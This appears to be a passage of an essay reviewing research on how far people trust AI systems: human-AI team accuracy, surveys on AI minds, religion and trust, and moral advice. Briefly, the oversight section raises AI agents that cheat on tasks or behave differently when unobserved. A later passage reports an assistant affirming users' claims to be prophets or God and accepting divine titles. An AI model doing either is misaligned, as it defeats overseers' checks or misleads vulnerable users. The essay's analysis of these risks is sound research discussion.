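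Many human–AI pairs succeed. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people working with a language model to manage stock did about 10% better than the best alternative without such a team. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems beat groups of either kind. The people and the AI systems made different mistakes, which cancelled out. Less accurate reviewers can still improve the result if they go wrong in different places, as the three reviewers in the example did. In the 2026 review, pairs also tended to do better when the human and the AI handled separate parts of the task, although this comparison was exploratory.

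Measured accuracy is a good reason to defer to an AI system wherever it is clearly stronger than the person using it, but it is hard to know where that is. Researchers wait for the results before comparing the human-AI pair with the better of the two partners, while a hospital has to decide beforehand which partner will be better.

### Uneven ability

A system's strengths can be a poor guide to its weaknesses. Humanity's First Exam consists of 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

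Part of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. A user with one question can reasonably go by the 97% figure, but anyone building an automated process that has to work every time needs the 89% figure.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed, so the scores do not measure how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less on visual questions than on text.

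This changes the advice to the reviewer in the worked example. Someone who is right 80% of the time overall may be right almost every time about mugs and steam, and should override the system there without hesitation, but should not override it on number theory. Uneven ability is a reason to avoid using one accuracy figure for every task, and to avoid assuming that a system that can prove a famous theorem can also count mugs, but it doesn't justify trusting AI less across the board.

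### Accuracy and motives

Lange adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority, which requires the source to be "able, and prepared" to help. A record of correct answers is good evidence that a system is able to help, but very little evidence that it is prepared to. Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressure. But the companies that build them are under considerable social and economic pressure, and training can give a system a goal its makers never intended.

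Oversight is partly meant to catch a system that is pursuing the wrong goal, and a good track record is weak protection against this. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of an agent's actions and find nothing harmful. If the unchecked actions are like the checked ones, the reviewers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 are harmful. Over a million actions, that still allows for almost 3,000 harmful ones. An agent with the wrong goal might also behave differently when nobody is likely to check, in which case the estimate would no longer hold. This worry is plausible because AI agents already cheat on some tasks, at rates that differ widely between models.

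The 93.5% calculation also treats every mistake as equally bad. An assistant that sends a company's passwords to a stranger once in 10,000 answers could be 99.99% accurate. The human-AI experiments mostly measured accuracy, speed or quality, so they could not show the value of a reviewer who slightly lowers the average but stops that one message. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may have to stay involved for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or because a system's aims do not match human values, even when the AI would score higher alone.

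Oversight of this kind need not reduce accuracy. In the worked example, the 15 extra mistakes came from replacing the system's answers with the reviewer's, and only examining the system's answers would have added none. Just as a bank accepts its cashiers' counts and still audits the tills, a hospital can accept the software's reading of a scan whenever the software is more reliable than its radiologists, and still investigate which patients' scans it misreads and limit what else it can do. An overseer who infers from the software's accuracy that it also means well would see no reason to keep auditing it.

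## Whether people do see AI as godlike, and whether religion is the cause

If only a few people believe AI systems are all-knowing, well-meaning minds, the danger to oversight is small, even if those few would oversee AI badly. Surveys give only indirect evidence of how many people believe this, because they mostly cover related beliefs, such as whether an AI system can plan or feel. Records of what people type to chatbots are more direct evidence, though they have their own problems.

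### What people say in surveys

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* reports a survey in which 975 US residents rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, a chicken, a corporation and an adult human. Each person saw a picture and a two-sentence description of about half of the 26. To measure agency, the researchers asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how far each one could make plans and work towards goals, and how far it could exercise self-control.

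The adult human scored 94 and the rock scored 4. The AI systems ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robotic puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy. Cicero's score was close to a chicken's. ChatGPT scored roughly in the middle of the AI systems on agency, and about the same as the rock on the capacity to feel pain and pleasure.

These people gave AlphaZero, a game-playing program, less than half the agency of an ordinary adult, even though they had been told that it plays chess better than the best human players. People can accept that a system has a superhuman skill without thinking it has a superhuman mind.

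Scores for moral agency were higher. This measure combined how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person with how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. A Tesla self-driving car scored 55, about the same as a chimpanzee and well below the corporation and the adult human. The researchers suggest that people were thinking of how much harm a car can do. If so, the score reflects the danger of driving more than any belief about the car's mind.

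The survey is weaker evidence against godlike attribution than the comparison with a chicken suggests. It had no questions about how much ChatGPT knows, how often it is wrong, or whether it means well. The question about self-control probably lowered the scores, because a program without urges has nothing to control. Respondents also did not rate God, so we cannot compare the ratings directly with those from the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues.

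An average can also hide a minority who answer very differently from everyone else. An average agency score of 35 could mean that everyone chose about 35, or that nine people in ten chose 28 and the tenth chose 98. Something like this seems to happen with the capacity to feel, where ChatGPT's average was no higher than a rock's. The same paper cites a nationally representative survey in which 10% of Americans believed that ChatGPT was sentient, meaning able to have positive and negative experiences.

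That figure comes from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which questioned 3,500 US adults in one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, one in five thought some AI systems were already sentient. People also attributed significantly more mind to AI than they had in 2021, and the median respondent expected sentient AI within five years.

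These people should not be counted as believers in a godlike AI, because sentience belongs to experience, the dimension on which Americans rate God low. Someone who worries that ChatGPT might suffer is thinking of it more as an animal or a child than as an oracle, and has no particular reason to accept its advice.

The same respondents did not assume that a powerful AI would be kind. 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. People who want to ban a technology may well think it will be extremely powerful, so these answers don't show that respondents doubted AI's power. The answers also date from the first half of 2023, when the systems people had tried were far weaker than today's.

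People were also lukewarm about AI's moral judgement. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 286 people answered on a five-point scale whose midpoint meant "somewhat". Their willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice averaged 2.38, and their rating of how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence averaged 2.62. Here too, a minority were more than "somewhat" willing to ask for advice, because the standard deviation of 1.22 is too large for everyone to have answered at or below the midpoint.

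To find out whether people see AI as godlike, researchers would have to ask about it more directly. They could ask people how many of a system's next hundred answers on some subject will be wrong, and then count the actual errors. They could also ask what people would conclude if an answer looked wrong to them. For the first question, the share of people who said "none" would be more informative than the average answer.

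### High trust in India

Most of these respondents were American, and trust in AI appears to be higher in some other countries. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises a 2022 study by Kapania and colleagues, who found that users in India often treat AI judgements as correct and safe whatever the stakes. This is close to believing that AI does not err. People whose trust came from experience would normally be more careful when the stakes were higher, because the same small error rate then does more harm.

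*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), which draws on interviews about AI in India, points to more ordinary sources of trust than religion, though religion is a possible explanation in such a religious country. Interviewees described strong hopes that AI would raise living standards. Many said that people saw the government's AI projects as a way to overcome old inefficiencies in delivering resources. AI's image as neutral and free of human involvement also gave it authority. In a 2019 international survey, Indians ranked first in calling AI exciting, futuristic and mostly good for society.

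A farmer who has struggled to get a payment from a slow or biased local official has a sensible reason to prefer a machine, even without believing it has a superior mind. That reason is sound only if the machine is more impartial, and the interviewees also described systems whose inputs, workings and results were all hidden from the public. With so little information, people would struggle to find out if their trust was misplaced.

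Comparing India with the United States cannot separate the effect of religion from the effects of people's experience of officials, their hopes for development or what they hear about AI. It would be better to compare more and less religious Indians who deal with the same offices and use the same systems.

### What users type to a chatbot

People's answers in a survey may not match how they behave when alone with a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025 to find out how often an AI assistant might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. It also measured several conditions that could make this more likely. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

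One of these conditions, which they call authority projection, is treating the assistant as an authority that offers superior or definitive guidance. A smaller Claude model first removed conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger one then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. The table gives Anthropic's published frequencies for the three higher steps, each with a sample phrase from the researchers' scale.

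| Level | How the user treats the assistant | Sample phrase | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally as an authority on a particular subject | "you're the expert on this" | 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | Regularly as having better judgement than the user | "you know better than me" | 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | As a sovereign or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | 1 in 3,900 |

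Only the severe level resembles godlike attribution. The mild level includes much that is reasonable, since a chatbot often knows more about a subject than the user. At 1 in 3,900, the whole sample would contain roughly 385 severe cases.

Oddly, the severe level was more common than the moderate one. For the other conditions and the three kinds of distortion, severe cases were the rarest, as one would expect if people move gradually from respect to submission. This suggests that many severe cases were a different kind of conversation from the start and did not develop out of ordinary trust.

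The content of the conversations supports this. The researchers sorted 539 of them by the role the user gave the assistant. The most common role was expert, mentor or adviser. The second was servant, with the user as master. The researchers were looking for the reverse, and these conversations were included because the rating model made errors. The remaining roles, in order, were owner or master, spiritual or divine figure, and parent or partner. Some of the conversations with a "master" were role-play, including "pet-play", and in others the phrase "Problem solved, my master" appeared among lines of code.

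In the divine group, users called the assistant "goddess", "Lord", "Archangel Michael" or "Prabhupada", after the founder of the Hare Krishna movement. They asked permission for routine things ("may I sleep now"), requested messages from the spirit world, and treated its statements about their souls and missions as guidance that needed no checking. Some deferred to it on marriage or changing careers, while others kept some judgement of their own.

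If each conversation counted towards only one role, the fourth most common of the five roles made up at most a quarter of the 539 conversations. That is fewer than 135, or less than 1 in 11,000 of the whole sample. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have as many as 9,000 of this kind each day.

We can't tell how many of these users meant it. One of the titles was "Nyarlathotep", a god from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and someone who calls a chatbot by that name is quite possibly writing fiction. To protect privacy, the researchers relied on summaries written by a language model, and they found the summaries were not always accurate.

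The rating model's mistakes also matter more when the cases are so rare. If it wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 10,000 as severe, those errors would account for 150 of the roughly 385 severe cases. When the researchers compared its ratings with a person's, more than 95% were within one step. But the frequency drops from 1 in 175 at mild to 1 in 8,500 at moderate, so errors of one step can greatly change the estimate.

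These errors would make the measure too high. Other features of the study would make it too low, and these are more relevant to overseers. The study measures only open submission, and people seldom say that they think a system is infallible. A developer who approves an agent's code without reading it may type only "looks good", and a user who believes every answer may just ask the next question. The first step of the analysis also removed purely technical conversations, where much professional oversight takes place.

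It also counts conversations rather than people, so one devoted user might account for dozens in a week, while someone who submits to the assistant's judgement only during a crisis might not appear that week at all. Users of other chatbots could behave differently.

Users who spoke in religious terms did not always see the AI as a god. In another group of conversations, users claimed to be prophets, chosen ones or God, and the assistant emphatically agreed. In a third, users saw themselves as saviours who would awaken the AI to consciousness, and someone who thinks an AI needs rescuing does not see it as all-powerful. The assistant sometimes accepted titles such as "goddess" or claimed to have a soul, so users' belief in its divinity may have come partly from its replies.

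Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with at least a moderate potential for distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. Signs that this had happened, such as the user regretting having sent a message that the assistant wrote, became more common as authority projection increased. The association was among the strongest for the four conditions they studied. But the same model rated authority projection and these signs from the same transcripts, and people in a desperate situation may be more likely both to submit to a chatbot and to act rashly.

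Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) write in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that millions of people have used chatbots framed as spiritual guides or even as deities. But a person can use one, as they would a prayer book, without thinking the software is divine. Some believers object strongly to combining AI with religion. When Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" in 2024, protests led the site to remove the chatbot's clerical title within two days.

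### Reminding people of God

Even if few people see AI as godlike, their belief might have religious causes, and religious thought might increase trust in AI without making anyone think it is divine. Researchers can test for an effect on trust by prompting some people to think about God and checking whether they then trust AI more than others do. The word-recognition experiment by Spatola and Urbanska showed that the ideas of God and AI are linked in memory, but it did not measure whether the link affects trust.

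*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports that, in eight experiments with 2,462 people in total, those who had God in mind were more willing to consider recommendations from an AI system and relied less on recommendations from humans. The choices included films, food, mutual funds and dental procedures. The experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

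They argue that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them how fallible humans are, and that they then favor AI because they rely less on human advisers. This explanation has little to do with any likeness between AI and God. If they are right, a reminder of the size of the universe might have the same effect, and the person need not think that the AI is wise.

Karataş and Cutright also tested whether people are more accepting of AI after thinking about God because both seem mysterious. Their results did not support this explanation. This counts somewhat against Keane and Tewari's argument that chatbots, like oracles, have authority because they are opaque, although the experiment tested brief reminders of God rather than long experience with an oracle.

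The paper ended with data on 53,563 people in 21 countries and their use of robo-advisers, programs that manage investments. Karataş and Cutright thought these data supported the experiments. Observational data are much weaker evidence about causes than experiments are, because people who think about God more also differ from others in age, income and access to a human financial adviser.

A year later another team repeated the five online experiments, closely following the original procedures, and did not find the effect. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of the five. If half of all participants chose the AI, a correlation of 0.03 would mean that about 51.5% chose it after thinking about God and 48.5% chose it otherwise. None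 of the effects on reliance on AI was statistically different from zero.

Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, concluded only that the evidence was less compelling than the first paper had made it seem. They did not repeat the other three experiments, and they could not say why the original results had failed to reappear. The experiments they repeated included one of the two on feeling small and the one on mystery, so there is now little reason to rely on either result. If thinking about God does not affect trust in AI, there is no effect for a feeling of smallness to explain.

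The original researchers, Karataş and Cutright, proposed in *Reply to Moore et al.* (2024) that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instruction to think about God and on what they already think of AI.

Both suggestions are reasonable, since someone who ignores an instruction to think about God can't be affected by it. But analysing only the people who complied is risky. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, and dropping people from either group can make them differ. People who willingly write about God are probably more religious than people who willingly write about a neutral subject, so a difference in their trust in AI might have existed before the writing task.

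Attitudes to AI may also have changed between the two sets of experiments, which would make the second suggestion hard to check by looking back. Researchers can test it by stating in advance which people should show the effect, such as those who start out distrusting AI, and then running the experiment again with enough of them.

Nine studies in one paper all found that reminders of God encourage people to take risks, supposedly because they expect divine protection. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports two large replications, with 1,104 people between them, that found no such effect. This is a reason not to give much weight to the three experiments on AI that nobody has repeated.

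Religion could still matter even if reminding people of God in an experiment has no effect. A few minutes of thinking about God online may not strengthen whatever habits of mind someone has formed through decades of daily prayer, or create those habits in anyone else. To study lasting habits, researchers have to compare religious and nonreligious people.

### Whether religious people trust AI more

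Zheng and colleagues did this with 695 Americans in two preregistered surveys, in March and September 2025. They balanced the sample by sex, age, ethnicity and politics. Participants reported how religious they were, how often they prayed and attended services, and how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot.

In two surveys, more religious participants asked chatbots for moral advice more often. This may be surprising, since the Vatican has cautioned against putting artefacts in God's place and Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on AI as an oracle. The correlation between religious practice and asking for such advice was 0.31 in one survey and 0.33 in the other, so religious practice was associated with about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked.

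The researchers compared several possible explanations using mediation analysis, which checks how far a link between two things shrinks once a third is taken into account. If religious people ask chatbots more only because they ask everyone more, they should not ask chatbots more than less religious people who ask others equally often.

Zheng and colleagues asked how often people sought moral advice from 13 sources other than AI, religious sources and their own reflection. Religious participants consulted these sources more too, and this accounted for most of the link. Religious life may encourage this habit of seeking advice, since believers often bring moral questions to clergy, scripture and one another.

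Perceived authority, measured by agreement that chatbots are trusted authorities for moral advice, accounted for a smaller part of the link. Of the results, this one best fits the view that people understand AI much as they understand gods. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people who are used to talking with a higher power may find a chatbot a natural partner for moral reflection.

The second survey also measured how humanlike people thought chatbots were, since religious people might more readily see minds in things, including chatbots. Seeing chatbots as humanlike did not help explain the link when the researchers tested the possible explanations together. This agrees with earlier research that found no relation between belief in God and a readiness to see human traits in things.

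A survey of this kind cannot show that religion came first. People who often use a chatbot may come to see it as an authority because it has helped them, so perceived authority could be a result of asking for advice rather than a reason for it. The questions about prayer, advice from other people and advice from chatbots also used the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more". Some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make all three rise together. It would also make the link shrink as it did in the study. This tendency probably does not explain the whole link, because people's ratings of their own religiousness, from a separate question, also predicted how often they sought a chatbot's advice.

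Even if the link is real, asking for advice is not the same as deferring to it. A woman who asks her priest, her sister and a chatbot whether to forgive her father can compare the chatbot's answer with two others. The habit of seeking advice, which explains most of the link, could therefore protect her from an AI system's mistakes. The researchers measured how often people asked, but did not test what they did when the answer was bad.

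Other surveys have produced conflicting results on whether religious people view AI more favorably. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* found that more religious students in Poland and the United Kingdom were more willing to express trust in AI. *God or the Machine?*, published in January 2026, linked religiosity to negative attitudes. Its first study examined anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and its second examined how much 411 religious Americans saw AI as a threat.

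These results may be compatible. A person can worry about what AI will do to society and still ask it for advice, just as many people worry about their phones and use them constantly. Fear and trust can have the same cause, since people who think AI is very powerful have reason both to consult it and to fear it. Believers are familiar with this combination, because a god who sees everything and punishes wrongdoing is frightening as well as helpful.

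The relation may just as well differ between countries or churches. Nearly three-fifths of Zheng and colleagues' participants were Christian, and each survey included only four Muslims and at most five Hindus. A church that teaches its members to be wary of idols could make them more sceptical of AI, while one that encourages them to look for guidance everywhere could make them less so.

The influence might also run from AI to religion. Jackson and colleagues found that reading about AI temporarily lowered people's religious conviction. If frequent use had the same effect over years, heavy users would tend to be less religious. Zheng and colleagues found the reverse, so either this effect is weak in daily life or something stronger offsets it.

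### Astrology and reasoning about God

Trust in AI might have less to do with religion than with a general readiness to believe in hidden sources of knowledge. In 2024 Eunhae Lee and colleagues gave people made-up predictions about their own behaviour, which the participants thought came from AI, astrology or a personality test. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the ones supposedly from AI.

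This result seems to fit the view that people treat AI as an oracle, but belief in AI also correlated with belief in the personality-based predictions. Some people may be easily convinced by a plausible description of themselves, whatever its supposed source. Predictions about one's own character are also unusually hard to check, so the same people might be quite strict with an AI system that forecast tomorrow's temperature.

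In *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, participants reasoned about God, rather than only being reminded of God, and watched a video of a robot. The researchers then measured how much of a mind participants attributed to the robot. Some participants had to give reasons against believing in God. The researchers expected that arguing against a widely shared belief would create inner conflict, which would lead people to attribute more agency to the robot.

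Writing an argument makes people think harder than a passing reminder does. But the predicted effect would come from the discomfort of arguing against a common belief. Arguing against democracy might produce the same effect, so finding it would not show that people had applied their idea of God to the robot. One of the two experiments also had only 123 participants. Moreover, seeing a mind in a robot is different from trusting its answers.

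A more useful experiment would change what people think God is like. Researchers could have one group of believers read scripture in which God knows everything and another read scripture in which God is surprised or changes his mind, then ask both groups how many errors they expect from an AI system. If people apply their own idea of God to AI, the first group should expect fewer errors.

### What the three views gain and lose

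This evidence most weakens the view that people understand AI much as they understand gods. People very rarely treat a chatbot openly as divine, and the best-known experiment to suggest that thoughts of God increase trust in AI did not hold up. One modest result still supports the view: AI's perceived authority partly accounts for the link between religion and seeking advice from AI. That result would be stronger support if religious people's extra trust in AI turned out to be larger on moral questions than on computer code.

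The weaker version of the view holds that believers and atheists share the same general habits for imagining gods and machines. It still stands because it predicts no effect of religion, but that also makes it hard to distinguish from the view that ordinary habits of judgement are enough.

That second view is better supported. A habit of asking many people for advice explains most of what religion seemed to explain, and trust in India could plausibly come from people's hopes for AI and its neutral image. The support would be stronger if the view had predicted these results in advance, since some ordinary habit can usually be found to fit a finding afterwards. The view also does not easily explain the few users who sincerely ask a goddess for permission to sleep. People do not normally treat even a trusted expert this way, although loneliness or mental illness might explain it better than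 either religion or ordinary deference.

The surveys mildly support the view that much deference to AI is justified. Most Americans do not seem to start with an inflated idea of AI's mind, and people who rate a champion chess program at less than half of human agency are unlikely to be in awe of it. But whether trust is justified depends on how accurate a system is, and moral advice has no agreed answers to check it against.

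Overseers can still trust AI systems too much. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people accepted a chatbot's faulty reasoning 73% of the time, while in Sharma and colleagues' data, users submitted to the assistant as a superior authority in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The two figures measure very different things, but the gap suggests that most people who follow an AI system's bad advice don't think of the system as a god.

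## How beliefs about an AI's mind change how far people follow it

People's beliefs about an AI system's mind can affect how they use it even if they don't think it is godlike. Someone who thinks a chatbot reasons well may follow its advice further than someone who thinks it only strings words together. Someone who thinks it has feelings may treat it differently from either. Most researchers have measured these beliefs alongside people's behaviour, and a few have changed the beliefs to see whether behaviour changes too.

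### Intelligence, feeling and advice

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their answer. The researchers measured advice-taking as the share of disagreements in which people switched. Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten of these, including knowing, reasoning and planning, made up what the researchers call intelligence, which is close to agency. The other ten, including fear, happiness and guilt, made up experience.

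On average, people rated ChatGPT 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience, and when it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 58% of the time. People who rated its intelligence 10 points higher switched about 3 percentage points more often, while those who attributed more experience to it switched somewhat less often. The data gave strong evidence against the idea that people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious took more of its advice.

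The researchers measured these beliefs but did not try to change them, so the result does not show that believing ChatGPT is intelligent makes people follow it. Long experience with chatbots might have led people both to hold this belief and to follow ChatGPT, but how often people used chatbots did not predict how often they switched. Another possible explanation is that people who were unsure of their geography thought more highly of ChatGPT and relied on it more.

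The advice attributed to ChatGPT actually came from earlier participants, who were right 62% of the time, about as often as the people they were advising. When two equally good sources disagree on a question with two possible answers, each is right about half the time, so switching neither helps nor hurts. Participants finished with the same accuracy they started with. The real ChatGPT would probably have done much better, and anyone who believed they were hearing from it had good reason to switch almost every time. People who rated its intelligence highly may therefore have judged ChatGPT correctly but overestimated the advice they were given.

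Researchers have to change such a belief to find out whether it has an effect. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) did this using two economic games in which people played with a robot partner. In the dictator game, the player decides how much money to give the partner, who has no say. In the trust game, the player sends the partner money, which triples on the way, and the partner decides how much to send back. The 150 participants read that the robot could or could not feel pain, and that it was or was not capable of "planning actions and exercising self-control".

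People gave more in the dictator game to a robot described in writing as able to feel pain, and sent more in the trust game to one described as able to plan. Each effect held whether or not the robot had the other ability. An earlier experiment with 730 people found a similar pattern by varying the robot's picture from machine-like to human-like. The written descriptions are better evidence, because pictures also differ in other ways, such as attractiveness.

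Trust in this game means expecting a partner to share, which is different from expecting an adviser to be right. People were not told that the robot was fair, so they may have assumed that a robot able to plan and control itself would also behave well. A more mundane explanation is that a robot that cannot plan any action cannot be expected to send money back. If so, the description reduced trust in the incapable robot and did not increase trust in the capable one. A group that read nothing about the robot's abilities would help to distinguish between these explanations.

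These results fit a godlike profile, high in agency and low in experience, somewhat better than a humanlike one, which is high in both. If people followed AI systems because they seemed human, attributing feelings to them should have increased trust. Instead, it was associated with taking less advice in the population task and made no difference in the trust game. But a score of 59 out of 100 for intelligence is far from omniscience, and neither team asked participants about God for comparison. Colombatto and colleagues add that their questions were factual, and that the capacity for emotion might matter more in advice about relationships or mental health.

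### From competence to good will

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined whether people who think an AI assistant is clever also think it means well. They showed 270 American Reddit users an assistant next to a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The users then rated how intelligent and humanlike the assistant was, and how far they trusted its ability, integrity (for example, whether it was honest) and benevolence (whether it had their best interests in mind).

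| Trust in the assistant's | Average rating out of 7 | Link with perceived intelligence | Link with humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 5.40 | 0.651 | 0.015 |
| Integrity | 4.81 | 0.493 | 0.071 |
| Benevolence | 4.14 | 0.364 | 0.335 |

Among people who found the assistant equally humanlike, those who rated its intelligence one standard deviation higher rated its benevolence 0.364 standard deviations higher. People who found it more intelligent also tended to find it more humanlike, with a link of 0.393, and the researchers' model links humanlikeness to benevolence at 0.335. This indirect path adds 0.393 × 0.335, or about 0.13, bringing the total link between intelligence and benevolence to about 0.50.

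If the link is causal, an assistant would seem to care more about its users with each new version that solved harder problems, even though its motives had not changed. Overseers would then worry less about whose interests it served just as it became able to do more damage by serving the wrong ones.

However, participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so someone who simply liked the assistant could have rated it highly on everything. The assistant also summarised a post about vaccines, and people who agreed with what they read may have found the assistant both clever and well-meaning. The influence could also run the other way, if people think better of the mind of anyone who seems to be on their side. The average benevolence rating was close to the midpoint of the scale, so most participants were not assuming much good will.

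In the study's experiment, Mao and colleagues randomly varied whether the assistant displayed one function or three, and whether it gave a short reason for its output. Displaying three functions raised perceived intelligence by only 0.128 on the same standardised scale, and this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If the whole link of 0.50 between perceived intelligence and benevolence were causal, this increase would raise benevolence by about 0.06. The measured change was 0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.12, so the experiment could not distinguish a strong causal link from none.

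*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers gave AI managers faces that looked more or less competent. How competent the face looked did not reliably change how warm people thought the manager was. But a competent-looking face is weaker evidence of ability than a year of right answers, and people may need something like that record before they assume good will. Researchers could test this by giving people either an accurate or an error-prone version of the same assistant for several weeks. They would then have both versions recommend a product that benefits the assistant's maker and count how many people in each group looked for an alternative.

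### Moral advice

A moral adviser needs both competence and good will, so people who infer one from the other should be especially likely to trust an intelligent machine on moral questions. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 758 people, mostly university students in Malaysia, who imagined asking a chatbot about dilemmas such as abortion or a conflict between faith and personal choice. Those who thought chatbots more intelligent also thought them more moral (a link of 0.198). Seeing chatbots as having their own intentions and independence was more strongly linked to thinking them moral (0.277). Accounting for respondents' religiosity and trust in AI raised the share of variation explained only from 30.6% to 30.9%. This was also a single survey, so it shares the weaknesses of the Reddit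 study.

People also rate the advice itself highly. In 2025 Dillion and colleagues reported that people found GPT-4o's moral advice more moral, thoughtful and correct than advice from the ethicist who answers readers' dilemmas in *The New York Times*. Such ratings may partly reflect good prose. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, which compared GPT-4's moral evaluations with those of undergraduates.

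Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced the difference in style by giving GPT-4 a sample of the columnist's writing to imitate. In a pilot study, people who did not know who wrote which advice chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said they would prefer advice from a human expert to advice from an AI 72.6% of the time. The second group read both pieces of advice with the sources named and chose the human's 53.2% of the time. The third group read both with the sources hidden and chose the human's 46.3% of the time.

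The large drop between the first two groups suggests that reluctance to ask a machine is a weak predictor of how people will judge its advice. But the two groups answered different questions. The first said whom they would prefer to hear from, and the second said which advice was more useful to the reader. This may explain part of the drop, since people can find a machine's advice useful and still want to talk to a human.

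Rating advice highly is also different from following it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, studied whether people follow ChatGPT's advice within weeks of its release. They asked it repeatedly, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed people one of these answers and asked them to judge a case in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a switch would divert the trolley to a track where it would kill one person. In the other, pushing a large stranger off a bridge would stop it.

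People's judgements shifted toward the advice they read, whichever side it took, and in the bridge version the advice changed which answer most people gave. Its influence was almost the same whether participants read that it came from ChatGPT or read the same words from "a moral advisor", with no mention of AI. If people had followed the advice because of what they believed about ChatGPT's mind, naming a different adviser should have changed its influence, unless they thought equally well of both. More likely, they were swayed by the arguments or simply by hearing a recommendation.

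The experiment may overstate how persuasive the advice was. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 participants who could afterwards say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was, and people who agree with advice may remember it better.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed this up with 1,925 people across two studies. ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, although some decisions, especially those based on negative emotions, were harder to shift. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced by both experts and ChatGPT, and this was unrelated to their trust in AI. Some deference may therefore depend more on people's self-doubt than on their beliefs about the machine.

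### Stated trust and behaviour

In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Yet the judgements they said they would have made without it also leaned towards the advice they had read, which suggests that it influenced them in a way they did not notice and a questionnaire cannot reveal.

People can also report trust in an AI that has no visible effect on what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated ChatGPT much more trustworthy than the human advisers (by 0.92 standard deviations). But average donations were £25.80 after talking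 to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment was a weak test of whether this trust changes behaviour, because ChatGPT mostly endorsed what people were already inclined to do, and such advice can't change their behaviour however much they trust it. It did this in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, compared with £36 for the humans. Yet when the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. If it had argued for that in conversation, the test would have been much better. People also thought an adviser was less manipulative the more it agreed with them, so some of the trust they reported may just have been pleasure at hearing their own view.

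Trust scales predict behaviour to some extent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a trust scale and how often they followed an AI system's advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. Questions about trust on a specific task seem to predict behaviour better than general ones. In the population task, switching correlated 0.58 with trust in ChatGPT's advice on that task and 0.41 with trust in its advice in general.

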